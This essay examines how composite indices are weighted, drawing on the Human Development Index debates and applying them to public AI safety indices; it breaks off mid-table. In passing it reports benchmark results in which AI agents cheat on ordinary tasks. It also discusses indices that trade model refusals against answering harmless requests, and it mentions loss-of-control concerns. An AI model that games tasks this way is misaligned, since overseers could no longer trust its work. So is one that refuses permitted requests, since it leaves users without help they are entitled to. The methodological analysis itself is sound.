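# Whose values should set the weights in public AI safety indices

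## How composite indices are built, and which ones rank AI safety

A public AI safety index ranks AI companies, or the models they build, by how well they guard against harm. The publisher collects separate measurements, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release or how often a model refuses to help someone build a weapon, and combines them into one score. Statisticians call this score a composite index and each measurement an indicator. Economists have built composite indices of development and wellbeing for decades, and they have argued for about as long over the weights, the numbers by which a publisher multiplies each part before combining them.

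The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers in six areas and counts each area equally. It ranks Meta fourth, just above the Chinese developer Z.ai. A reader worried about harm that AI does now, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm or leak private data, would swap the two, because Z.ai earned a C- for current harms and Meta a D-. A reader worried about loss of control, meaning AI systems that their makers can no longer correct or stop, would have little reason to put either one ahead, because both got an F for "existential safety". Meta ranks higher because of its grades in the other four areas and the equal weighting. Both readers have understood the grades correctly, but they would weight them differently, and the published ranking can use only one set of weights.

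### From measurements to a score

The Human Development Index (HDI), with which the United Nations Development Programme has compared countries since 1990, is a convenient model because it has only four indicators. They are life expectancy at birth, the average schooling of adults, the schooling that a child starting school can expect, and national income per head. The Programme groups them into three domains: health, education and standard of living. (The wellbeing literature says "dimension" where the AI safety indices mostly say "domain".)

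Choosing the indicators settles part of the weighting. Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, point out that anything left out gets a weight of zero. The HDI, for example, leaves out political freedom.

Years and dollars cannot be added together, so the builder next has to put the measurements on one scale, a step known as normalisation. For life expectancy, the Programme sets a floor of 20 years and a ceiling of 85. It subtracts the floor from a country's figure and divides by the difference between ceiling and floor, so a life expectancy of 72 becomes (72 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.80. It treats income in the same way, with a floor of $100 and a ceiling of $75,000, but takes logarithms first. An extra $1,000 per person therefore adds about 0.105 to the income score of a country at $1,000 and about 0.003 to that of a country at $50,000. Taking logarithms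 is a judgement about how much money matters to poor and rich people, and the builder makes it before setting any weights.

Health, education and standard of living each get a third of the weight, and the two schooling indicators split education's third.

The aggregation rule is the formula that combines the weighted scores. Until 2010 the Programme took the arithmetic mean of the three domains. Since then it has taken the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. Suppose one country scores 0.7 in every domain, while another scores 0.9 in health, 0.3 in education and 0.9 in standard of living. The arithmetic mean is 0.70 for both. The geometric mean is 0.70 for the first country and 0.62 for the second. A rule that took the lowest score would give the second country 0.30. All three rules treat the domains alike, but they give the second country different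 scores because they differ in how much offsetting they allow, meaning how far a good score in one domain can make up for a bad score in another.

Decancq and Lugo write the whole family of rules as one formula. If I₁ to Iₘ are the normalised scores in m domains and w₁ to wₘ are weights that sum to one, the index is

I = (w₁I₁^β + … + wₘIₘ^β)^(1/β)

When β = 1, the index is the weighted arithmetic mean. Decancq and Lugo define it at β = 0 as the weighted geometric mean, the rule the HDI uses. As β falls towards minus infinity, the index approaches the lowest score. After choosing the indicators, a builder therefore has to decide how to normalise them, what β to use and what weights to set. Most of the wellbeing indices that Decancq and Lugo reviewed use a linear rescaling and an average. They consider both choices open to challenge because either can change the ranking.

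Weights can change a ranking a great deal. Decancq and Lugo cite a 1987 study in which Becker and colleagues ranked 329 American metropolitan areas by quality of life, using measures such as climate, health, security and economic performance. Depending on the weights, 134 of them could come first.

In the last step, the builder publishes the index and decides how much to reveal besides the ranking. Readers can recalculate the index with different weights if they have the domain scores, the original weights and the aggregation rule, but not if they have only the ranking. Decancq and Lugo begin their survey with a passage in which Sudhir Anand and Amartya Sen ask builders to make the judgements behind their weights clear enough for the public to dispute.

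### Where weights come from

The builder of an index can set its weights in four ways. The first is to give every domain the same weight. The second is to let experts choose the weights based on their knowledge of the field. The third is to calculate the weights from the data, for instance so that two domains that rise and fall together do not count twice. The fourth is to base the weights on what matters to the public, either by asking people directly or by inferring it from how satisfied they are with their lives.

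Decancq and Lugo sort the methods differently, by what goes into them, and arrive at three classes.

- *Data-driven* weights depend only on how the scores are distributed. The builder may use the frequency of each deprivation, apply a statistical technique to the correlations between domains, or give each country the weights that flatter it most.
- *Normative* weights depend only on value judgements about how much of one thing is worth how much of another. Equal weights belong here, as do expert opinion and market prices.
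- *Hybrid* weights combine the distribution of scores with people's own valuations, which researchers either ask for directly or infer from reported happiness.

Equal weights belong to the normative class, along with expert opinion. This is surely right, because giving health and income the same weight is a judgment about their relative importance, even if it can look like the absence of a choice. Price-based weights are of little use for AI safety, since things like whistleblower protection have no market price.

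The classification leads Decancq and Lugo to a dilemma. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. If he was right, data-driven weights lack a foundation, because the facts about how countries score do not settle what makes a life good. The same problem arises for AI indices. If a statistician took the scores of nine AI companies and gave the most weight to the domain in which they differ most, the weights would reflect where the companies differ but give no reason to think that a gap in whistleblower protection matters more, or less, than a gap in watermarking.

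Normative weights avoid Hume's problem, but they must reflect somebody's values, and people disagree about the good life. Decancq and Lugo cite Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950, which proves that no method of merging individual judgements into a collective one can satisfy a certain set of reasonable conditions. Whatever weights the builder picks, some people's lives will be measured by values they do not hold, which Decancq and Lugo call a form of paternalism. The objection applies differently to AI safety indices, because they rate companies rather than people's lives. The people affected by someone else's values are those who rely on the ranking and everyone who bears the risks that the companies create.

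Decancq and Lugo concede that hybrid methods, which try to avoid both problems, may run into both. They think it less risky to give up on a single set of weights. The builder instead states a wide range of acceptable weights and ranks only those pairs of countries whose order stays the same across that range, which leaves some pairs unordered. A few pairs keep their order under any weights, because one country scores at least as well as the other in every domain and better in at least one. This relation is called dominance, and ranking such a pair doesn't require deciding whose values should set the weights.

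### Indices that grade companies

The AI safety indices of December 2026 fall into two groups. Company indices grade a developer's practices, mostly from documents, while model indices score how an AI model behaves in tests. A developer's results on the two can differ, since a company with careful procedures may release a model whose safeguards fail under attack, and a company where staff are afraid to report problems may release a well-behaved one.

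The broadest of the company indices is the one our two readers opened. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment looks at how a company tests its current models for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders take part.
- Current Harms combines results on safety benchmarks with privacy, watermarking, the record of safety incidents and military use.
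- Safety Frameworks concerns a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risk.
- Existential Safety concerns preparation for future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying on AI safety laws.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they know. The grades follow the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

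This index depends much more on experts' judgment than the HDI does. An expert reads evidence as different as a benchmark result and a whistleblowing policy, decides which indicators matter most, and gives a letter grade, without a formula to put them on one scale. Only the final step, a plain average of six domains, is ordinary index arithmetic. Each domain makes up a sixth of the result, even though Information Sharing contains ten indicators and Existential Safety four. The indicators also change between editions. For the summer edition, the institute added major safety incidents and military use to Current Harms, so both went from a weight of zero to whatever weight each expert chose.

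SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates only companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses twelve of them against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. The team groups the criteria into four equally weighted dimensions (identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance). Within each dimension, it weights the criteria by its own view of their importance. For some criteria the team takes the better of two scores instead of an average, because a company can reach the same goal by different routes. For example, a company that does not evaluate its models rigorously itself can still earn full marks by having third parties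 do it.

Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that the team graded, and the Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

The two company indices rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta, at 21%, a point above Google DeepMind, whereas the Future of Life Institute ranks Google DeepMind third, with 2.01, and Meta fourth, with 1.32. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each index covers. They credit only what a company commits to in its framework, where Meta is more explicit about how risks could turn into harm and Google DeepMind leaves itself more discretion. Other assessments also credit safety research and the reports that companies publish with their models. One can also describe the disagreement in terms of weights.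 The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain, though its own experts do the scoring. The indicators that make up SaferAI's whole rating therefore make up a sixth of the institute's, and SaferAI gives the other five sixths a weight of zero.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models first published its Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 and has updated it since. The index scores how much developers disclose about their models, with one point for each of 100 indicators. It belongs in the list with a reservation, because a developer that disclosed every flaw of a dangerous model could score well. Another scorecard, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, was last updated in September 2025.

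Grading from documents depends on companies' claims being true, and no weighting scheme can fix that weakness. The Future of Life Institute cannot check these claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Stelling and colleagues also take the frameworks at face value, but they note that xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without the usual report.

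### Indices that test models

Testing a model directly avoids that problem. It brings in another, because the publisher now has to weigh one kind of failure against another.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis announced the newest model index, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, in *Toward a safer future* on 1 December 2026. It combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether a model's refusals hold up against common tricks for getting round them. For now, the firm limits the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns, among them offensive hacking, child abuse, self-harm, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where much depends on context. Leaving these subjects out makes the index less controversial, but it also gives them a weight of zero. Neither of our two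 readers gets everything they want from the index. One wants privacy included. The other wants to know whether anyone could still stop a model, which is only loosely related to what the index measures, how a model answers requests.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests alone, so Artificial Analysis also measures how often a model answers harmless ones. It combines the two rates in a "refusal-weighted mean", which it justifies by the gravity of the harms. An example with invented figures shows how the weight can change the ranking. A cautious model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while an obliging model refuses 85% and answers 95%. Under an arithmetic mean with equal weights, the obliging model wins by 90 to 82.5. With a weight of 0.8 on refusals, the cautious model wins by 90 to 87. The order changes at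 a weight of about 0.71. A hospital that wants a helpful assistant could defend a weight below that, and a government that fears bioweapons could defend one above it.

Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, released its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on the same day. The tracker has reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas, including chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, harmful content and bias. Gray Swan publishes each benchmark's results separately and leaves readers to combine them, so the tracker is a collection of indicators rather than a composite index.

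For some pairs of models that is enough. In Gray Swan's tests, attacks on the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Astra cheated on 0.8% of ordinary tasks and Neon on 8.0%. Astra did better on all three of these benchmarks, so both of our readers would put it first. Comparing the models across the whole tracker would be harder, since Gray Swan lists sixteen results for Astra and only eight for Neon.

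### Who discloses the weights

The publishers differ in how much of the weighting a reader can inspect.

| Index | What it covers | Scale | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | Practices of 9 companies | 0 to 4.3, with letter grades | Equal across six domains; not fixed for indicators |
| SaferAI's ratings, Stelling and colleagues | Safety frameworks of 12 companies | 0 to 100% | Equal across four dimensions; criterion weights in an appendix |
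| Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford | Developers' disclosures | 0 to 100 points | One point for each indicator |
| Safety Index, Artificial Analysis | Refusals and harmless answers of AI models | One score from two rates | Refusals count for more |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker, Gray Swan | Misuse and agent behaviour of AI models | A separate result for each of 17 benchmarks | Left to the reader |

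SaferAI and Stanford disclose the most. Someone who thinks SaferAI gives governance too much weight can change the number and recalculate the ranking. The Future of Life Institute allows this only at the domain level. It publishes a grade for each of its six domains, so anyone can reweight them, but it keeps the individual experts' grades confidential. It has no list of indicator weights to publish because the experts never had to write one down. Artificial Analysis discloses the direction of its weighting with the phrase "refusal-weighted", but not the size, which decided the winner in the invented example above.

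Gray Swan's approach comes closest to the advice to do without a single set of weights, but others can still choose weights when the publisher doesn't. Two days after the launch, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) presented the tracker as a ranking of models by how often their agents cheat. Cheating is one of 17 benchmarks, so this ranking gives it all the weight and gives none to the others, including biological weapons.

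## What a weight means and how much influence it has

A weight is easy to interpret when one benchmark has all of it, but harder when several components share it. If a publisher states that governance counts for a sixth of its index, this strictly means only that the publisher multiplies each governance score by one sixth before adding it to the rest. It does not imply that a gain in governance makes up for an equal loss elsewhere, or that governance accounts for about a sixth of the differences between companies, although readers may take it to mean either.

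The trade-off rate is how much of one domain makes up for losing a unit of another. A domain's influence is how much its scores drive the differences in the final scores. In 2010 health's published weight in the Human Development Index stayed at a third, but the trade-off rate between health and income changed so much in some poor countries that economists argued about it for years.

### The trade-off rate

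Decancq and Lugo derive the trade-off rate from their general index, in which β sets how easily one domain can offset another. They ask how much of domain 2 someone could give up in return for one more unit of domain 1 if the index is to stay where it is. Economists know this quantity as the marginal rate of substitution. To find it, one divides the effect of a small change in domain 1 by the effect of a small change in domain 2:

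trade-off rate = (w₁/w₂) × (I₁′/I₂′) × (I₂/I₁)^(1−β)

The first factor is the ratio of the weights, so doubling w₁ doubles the rate. I₁′ and I₂′ are the slopes of the normalisation, or how much each normalised score rises when the raw measurement rises by one unit. The last factor compares the two normalised scores. With an arithmetic mean (β = 1), its exponent is zero, so it equals 1 and has no effect. With a lower β, an extra unit counts for more in a domain where the country or company does badly and for less where it does well.

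So the published weights supply only one of the three parts. A hypothetical index shows how the slopes can change the trade-off between two measures even when the weights stay the same. Suppose a builder gives half the weight to the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses and half to the number of outside groups that tested it, then takes the arithmetic mean. If each outside group earns 20 points, up to a maximum of five groups, one more group offsets a fall of 20 percentage points in refusals. If each earns 10 points, up to a maximum of ten groups, one more group offsets a fall of only 10 percentage points.

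Under a geometric mean, this change would not affect the trade-off rate. Halving all the scores for outside testing halves the slope but doubles the ratio in the last part of the formula, so the two effects cancel. (In general, multiplying a domain's scores by *a* multiplies its trade-off rate by *a*^β, which is 1 when β = 0.) *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation* (Decancq and Lugo, 2008) cites a result by Udo Ebert and Heinz Welsch that the geometric mean is the only rule whose ranking stays the same under any rescaling of this kind. But the ranking can still change when a builder moves the floor of a scale, and the floor mattered a good deal for the HDI.

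### What the HDI pays for a year of life

Health and standard of living have equal weights in the HDI, so the tradeoff between them depends only on how much each score rises with an extra year of life or dollar of income. In a poor country with an income of $1,000 per head and a life expectancy of 60, under the current floors and ceilings, one more year of life raises the health score by 1/65, or about 0.0154, and one more dollar per head raises the income score by about 0.00015. The ratio of these is about 102, so under an arithmetic mean the country could lose a year of life expectancy, gain about $102 per head, and keep the same index.

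Because the income scale is logarithmic, that price would be about 10% of income everywhere, or roughly $5,090 in a country with an income of $50,000. With the geometric mean, the price also depends on how a country's income and health scores compare. The poor country scores 0.35 for income and 0.62 for health, so its price for a year of life falls from $102 to $58. In the rich country, if people live to 80, the two scores are almost equal and the price rises only slightly, to about $5,180.

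For the geometric mean the whole calculation reduces to a short formula:

price of one year = income × ln(income / income floor) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

The ceilings have cancelled out, but the price still depends on the floors. If the Programme raised the income floor from $100 to $500, the price of a year of life in the poor country would drop from $58 to $17. The floor looks like a technical detail, and I doubt many readers of the index would see it as a decision about the value of life.

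In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), Martin Ravallion, then head of the World Bank's research group, calculated how much income the new index treated as equal in value to an extra year of life. The figure was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and cut life expectancy by a year would have raised the country's score. Ravallion presented the results to a wider audience in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011).

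The old arithmetic mean also produced large gaps between rich and poor countries. Under it, Decancq and Lugo put the price of a year of life at nearly $7,000 in Belgium and $300 in Côte d'Ivoire. The logarithm alone produces such a gap, because it makes the price proportional to income. But in Ravallion's figures, the price is over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, while income is only 460 times higher. The remaining factor of about 37 comes from the last part of the trade-off formula, the ratio of the two scores. Zimbabwe's price was less than 0.3% of its income instead of about 10%, so its income score was around 3% of its health score. Switching to the geometric mean lowered the price of a year in all but eight of the 169 countries.

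Ravallion also found distortions in the other direction. According to the journal version of *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), the new index gives extra schooling a value many times its economic return.

Rodríguez (2010), the Programme's head of research on the Human Development Report, defended the index in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. He replied that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, not welfare. Societies also value things other than capabilities, so on this view it is a mistake to read the trade-off rates as the value of a life. Rodríguez argued that a year of life has a high price in rich countries only because extra income adds little to people's capabilities there.

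Rodríguez's second argument was about offsetting. The longer version of *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* gives the example of a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic. Such a country ought to care more about health than it did before, but under the old formula the value of a gain in health did not depend on how bad health had become. Any index that corrects this will put a high value on whatever a country lacks most, so in a country with almost no income, it will put a low value on a year of life relative to income.

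Ravallion (2010) answered in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that Rodríguez's position was inconsistent. If trade-off rates are irrelevant to the index, there was no reason to abandon the old formula, whose only fault was its trade-off rates. An index can also let the rates vary without letting them fall to 51 cents. Ravallion preferred Satya Chakravarty's proposed index, which generalises the old HDI.

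Ravallion is more convincing on capabilities. The capabilities argument explains why a dollar counts for little in Qatar, but the figure that shocked people was Zimbabwe's. Defending that figure would mean claiming that 51 cents a year adds as much to someone's capabilities as another year of life, which nobody did. On offsetting, Rodríguez's point about the epidemic stands, and Fleurbaey (2019), in *On Human Development Indicators*, also argues for making the domains partly complementary because balanced development matters for people and societies. Neither argument justifies the particular size of the effect near the income floor.

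It is less clear how much the trade-off rates matter to someone who only wants to compare countries. Rodríguez calculated that sub-Saharan Africa's average HDI was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one. Ravallion, holding the data constant, considered the downward revision for the poorest countries sizeable. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* reports that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-off rates than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings. A builder who gets the trade-off rates right may still not like the results, which also depend on how the countries' scores are spread.

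### Influence on the results

Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli, then at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed a way to measure a domain's influence in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013). They use Karl Pearson's correlation ratio, which compares two variances:

influence of a domain = variance of the average index score at each level of the domain ÷ variance of all index scores

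Governance's influence, for example, depends on how much the average index score varies between groups when companies are grouped by governance score. Its influence is close to 100% if the averages vary nearly as much as the individual companies' index scores, and zero if every group has the same average. When the relationship between a domain's score and the index score is linear, the measure equals their squared correlation. It uses variance across the ranked companies or countries, whereas sensitivity analysis applies a similar formula to variance across an index builder's uncertain choices.

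Suppose an index is the arithmetic mean of two uncorrelated domains. Each has a weight of 0.5, but scores have a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 3 in the second. Multiplying by the weights gives standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5, and squaring these gives variances of 0.25 and 2.25. The total is 2.5, so the first domain has an influence of 10% and the second 90%. A one-point gain in one domain still offsets a one-point loss in the other. The second domain dominates the ranking only because companies differ more in it. A domain in which every company gets the same score has no influence, however high its weight.

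With these data, the two domains cannot have both equal trade-off rates and equal influence. To equalise their influence, the builder would have to raise the first weight to 0.75 and cut the second to 0.25, and a point in the first domain would then offset three points in the second. A builder who had chosen equal weights because a point in each domain seemed equally important would have to give up that judgement. Influence also depends on which companies are ranked. If a company with a very low score in the first domain joins, that domain gains influence even though nobody's values have changed.

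Correlation between domains makes their influence harder to control. If two domains have equal weights, equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.8, each has an influence of 90%. The figures add up to 180% because each domain's scores partly predict the other's. If the second weight were zero, the index would be identical to the first domain, but the second would still have an influence of 64%, the square of 0.8. No pair of non-negative weights could give the first domain ten times the influence of the second.

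Paruolo and colleagues examined six composite indices, including the HDI and two popular university league tables, and found that in many cases an indicator's declared importance was very different from its measured influence. Often, because of correlations in the data, no set of non-negative weights would have produced the declared importance. William Becker, Saisana, Paruolo and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and Importance in Composite Indicators*, developed a procedure that searches for the weights that bring the indicators' influence closest to chosen values. They tried it on three indices, covering natural resource governance, countries' contributions to the rest of the world, and the capacity of land to retain water.

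Correlation can also reveal that an index counts one quality twice. Suppose three indicators have equal weights and equal standard deviations, but two are nearly identical and the third is unrelated to them. The quality that the two share then has an effective weight of two thirds and an influence of 80%. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) combines four sub-scores into a safety score for language models. Two of the sub-scores correlate at 0.996, so the safety score counts the success rate of attacks twice, as Pal acknowledges.

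A high correlation between two indicators does not prove double counting, however. Health and income rise and fall together across countries, but they are different things, and a person can be rich and ill. Index builders can use correlations to find indicators that may overlap, but they have to consider what the indicators mean to decide whether they measure one quality or two.

### What a refusal is worth

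AI safety indices rarely come with trade-off rates, but a reader can work some of them out. The Future of Life Institute weights its six domains equally, so a grade point in one offsets a grade point in any other. A company that rises from a D to a B in Information Sharing can fall from a C to an F in Existential Safety without lowering its overall score. Converting the letters to numbers is itself a normalisation. On the usual American scale, an F is worth 0 and a D- is worth 0.7, while each later step adds 0.3 or 0.4. Moving from an F to a D- therefore adds about twice as much as any other one-step improvement. A domain's influence is separate from these trade-off rates, because it depends on how much the nine companies' grades in that domain differ.

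The trade-off rate in Artificial Analysis's "refusal-weighted mean" is harder to work out because it depends on the weight and the kind of mean, and the phrase does not specify either. Under an arithmetic mean with a weight of w on refusals, one percentage point of refusals offsets w/(1 − w) points of harmless answers. That is 1.5 points at a weight of 0.6 and 4 points at a weight of 0.8.

Other kinds of mean would give different trade-off rates for different models. The table uses the two invented models from earlier, a cautious one that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, and an obliging one that refuses 85% and answers 95%. The middle columns show how many more percentage points of harmless requests a model must answer to make up for a one-point drop in refusals of harmful ones, when refusals have a weight of 0.8. The last column shows the weight on refusals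 above which the cautious model scores higher.

| Kind of mean | Rate for the cautious model | Rate for the obliging model | Cautious model wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (β = 1) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.71 |
| Geometric (β = 0) | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.73 |
| Harmonic (β = −1) | 2.2 | 5.0 | 0.75 |

At a weight of 0.72, the cautious model would win under an arithmetic mean and lose under a geometric one. The choice of mean has only a small effect here because both models do fairly well on both tests, but the effect would be larger for a model that refused almost everything.

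A trade-off rate of four is also easier to argue about than a weight of 0.8. It means that refusing one more of every hundred harmful requests is worth refusing four more of every hundred harmless ones. The rate understates how many harmless requests would be refused for each harmful one stopped, because harmful requests are presumably much rarer. If one request in a thousand were harmful, then among 100,000 requests this trade would stop one harmful request and turn away about 4,000 harmless ones. Many people would accept that to block instructions for making a biological weapon. They might not for a milder harm, but a single weight applies the same rate to everything the index covers.

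Refusals could also have less influence than their weight suggests. Suppose that the standard deviation across models is 3 points for refusal rates and 12 for harmless answers, and that the two are uncorrelated. In an arithmetic mean with a weight of 0.7 on refusals, refusals would account for 25% of the variance in the index and harmless answers for 75%. The two would have equal influence if the weight on refusals were 0.8. These figures are invented, but it is plausible that refusal rates vary much less than harmless answers for harms that nearly every developer trains its models to refuse.

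An index gives no weight to the harms it leaves out. Artificial Analysis published its index with a classification of risks, which it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft and with support from other companies. The classification has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. The index covers parts of cybersecurity and content and leaves the other three areas for later versions. It includes only four of the classification's 15 examples of risks. The 11 it leaves out include the disclosure of personal information, deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and non-consensual sexual imagery.

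Artificial Analysis says its industry partners identified the included harms as the most worrying. Consulting them is a sensible start, but it means that companies that build, sell or secure AI systems helped decide which harms count. People whose intimate images or medical records an AI model has exposed might have chosen different ones.

A harm that the index omits, such as leaking personal data, can still have some influence on the ranking if models that do well on a measured harm, such as refusing to help with hacking, also tend to protect personal data. But the omitted harm's trade-off rate is zero, so a developer's score would stay the same whether its model became twice as likely to leak personal data or the developer spent a year fixing the problem.

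## Equal weights

The easiest way for a publisher to weight the harms an index covers is to give them all the same weight. Decancq and Lugo found equal or arbitrary weights to be the most common choice in indices of wellbeing, and both the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI weight their domains equally. But Decancq and Lugo also quote two economists, Chowdhury and Squire, who called equal weighting "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong". Its defenders make several separate arguments, so an objection that refutes one may not refute another.

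### Not knowing which domain matters more

One defence of equal weights is that a builder with no reason to favour any domain should treat them all alike, a rule that philosophers call the principle of indifference. Decancq and Lugo give the example of Mayer and Jencks, who in 1989 combined ten kinds of hardship into one measure. They would have preferred to weight each hardship by its importance to legislators and the public, but they had no reliable way to find that out, so they counted all ten equally.

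The argument can be made precise. Suppose that some set of weights is right, that nobody knows which, and that the builder's uncertainty is the same for every domain. Each of the m domains then has an expected weight of 1/m. An arithmetic mean is linear in its weights, so

expected score = E[w₁]I₁ + … + E[wₘ]Iₘ = (I₁ + … + Iₘ)/m

The equally weighted score is therefore the builder's best estimate of the score that the right weights would give. (With a geometric mean, the same is true of the logarithm of the score.)

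The weak point in justifying equal weights by ignorance is the assumption that the builder is equally uncertain about every domain. Stanford's transparency index gives a developer one point for disclosing how it organises its staff and one point for evaluating a model's risks before release and publishing the results. Most people who thought about those two items for a minute would have a view on which matters more. Builders can also reduce their uncertainty. Mayer and Jencks lacked information about what other people thought, and a survey could have supplied some of it.

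A deeper problem is that the principle's answer depends on how the possibilities are listed. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book would give red a probability of one half if the options were "red" and "not red", but one third if they were "red", "blue" and "any other colour". John Maynard Keynes raised this kind of difficulty in 1921. Index builders face it whenever they decide how many domains to have.

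### Equal importance as a moral judgement

According to Decancq and Lugo, the Human Development Index uses equal weights mainly because its builders consider health, education and standard of living equally important. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme began publishing in 2010, is based on the same judgement. It measures each household's poverty in the same three domains and gives each domain a third of the weight.

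Calling the domains equally important is a more honest defence of equal weights, because it is openly a value judgement. Paruolo and colleagues call both the choice of the HDI's three domains and their equal importance normative. But a value judgement needs reasons, and it is hard to justify calling health and income equally important without specifying how much of each is being compared. The HDI's published weights were equal throughout the years when Ravallion criticised the value it implied for a year of life.

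Equality also matters morally between people in a way that it doesn't between domains. A voter is wronged if their ballot counts for half of anyone else's, but a whistleblowing policy can't be wronged by getting 5% of an index. Any case for weighting domains equally must therefore rest on what each domain does for people, and it must be made separately for each one.

For AI safety, the case for equal weights is still thin. The Future of Life Institute says it includes a domain for existential safety because leading governance frameworks don't address the subject explicitly and prominent researchers consider planning for it urgent. This is a good reason to include the domain, but it doesn't justify giving it exactly the same weight as Information Sharing. Someone who took the word "existential" literally would want to give it much more.

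### Simplicity and the freedom to cheat

Equal weights are easy to explain, and any reader can check the calculation. Committing to them also removes an obvious way to cheat, because a publisher who sets weights after seeing the scores can often find some that put a favoured company first.

A publisher that uses equal weights can still give one subject more weight by rearranging the domains. If an index has six equal domains and its publisher splits one of them in two, the subject of that domain goes from 16.7% of the total to 28.6%, while each of the others falls to 14.3%. A publisher who announced a weight of 28.6% would have to defend it, but splitting a domain looks like routine reorganization. Equal weighting therefore limits the publisher's influence only to the extent that the publisher commits to a fixed list of domains and indicators before the scores come in.

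Equal weights do nothing to stop companies from gaming an index, and may even help them. When every indicator earns the same point, a company that wants a better score will start with the easiest ones. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2023) warned that developers might pick up points this way without becoming meaningfully more transparent. In the latest edition, 9 of 13 companies earned the point for naming the supplier of their computing power. None earned the point for measuring and disclosing how much a model's training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate it, which outsiders need to know to interpret the test results.

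Simplicity also does not guarantee that people will accept the result. *Are All Indicators Equal?*, a paper about an American index of child wellbeing, argues that equal weighting could damage the index's validity and acceptance, and describes ways to rank the indicators by importance instead.

### When the weights hardly matter

Some builders defend equal weights by arguing that the choice of weights has little effect on the ranking. If companies that do well in one domain also do well in the others, most sets of weights will rank them similarly, so the builder may as well choose the simplest.

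This is arithmetically correct. Suppose two domains have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.8, about what Srinivasan reported in 1994 for the domains of the HDI. Changing the weights from 50–50 to 80–20 produces an index that has a correlation of 0.98 with the original. If the domains were uncorrelated, the correlation between the two indices would be 0.86.

But the argument supports 80–20 just as well as 50–50, so it is a reason not to worry about weights rather than a reason to make them equal. Even with a correlation of 0.98, neighbours in the ranking can change places, which matters a great deal to those being ranked. With other data, weights matter much more. In the study of 329 American metropolitan areas by Becker and colleagues, 59 could come either first or last, depending on the weights. The Centre for the Study of Living Standards (2012) gives a weight of 0.25 to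 each of four components in its Index of Economic Well-being (consumption, wealth, equality and economic security). It describes these weights as controversial and acknowledges that changing them changes the outcome. Whether weights matter depends on the particular set of scores, so an index's builder can find out only by trying other weights.

### Equal at which level?

The most serious objection to all of these arguments is that indicators come in groups of different sizes, so giving the groups equal weights gives the indicators unequal weights, and vice versa. *Weights*, a chapter from the methodology of an index with 27 indicators, notes that weighting the index's indicators equally would weight its groups unequally.

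The Multidimensional Poverty Index gives its three dimensions equal weight, and giving its ten indicators equal weight instead would change which households count as poor. Health and education have two indicators each, and standard of living has six, so a malnourished household member counts for a sixth of the total and a lack of electricity for an eighteenth. A household is poor if its deprivations add up to at least a third. One that has lost a child and has a malnourished member reaches exactly a third and counts as poor, even if it lacks nothing else. One that lacks only electricity, clean water, adequate sanitation and clean cooking fuel reaches four eighteenths, or 22%, and doesn't. If all ten indicators had the same weight, the first household would score 20% and the second 40%, so only the second would be poor.

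The AI Safety Index has 37 indicators, divided very unevenly among six domains. The table compares each domain's share of the total when domains are weighted equally with the share it would have if indicators were weighted equally.

| Domain | Indicators | Share with equal domains | Share with equal indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
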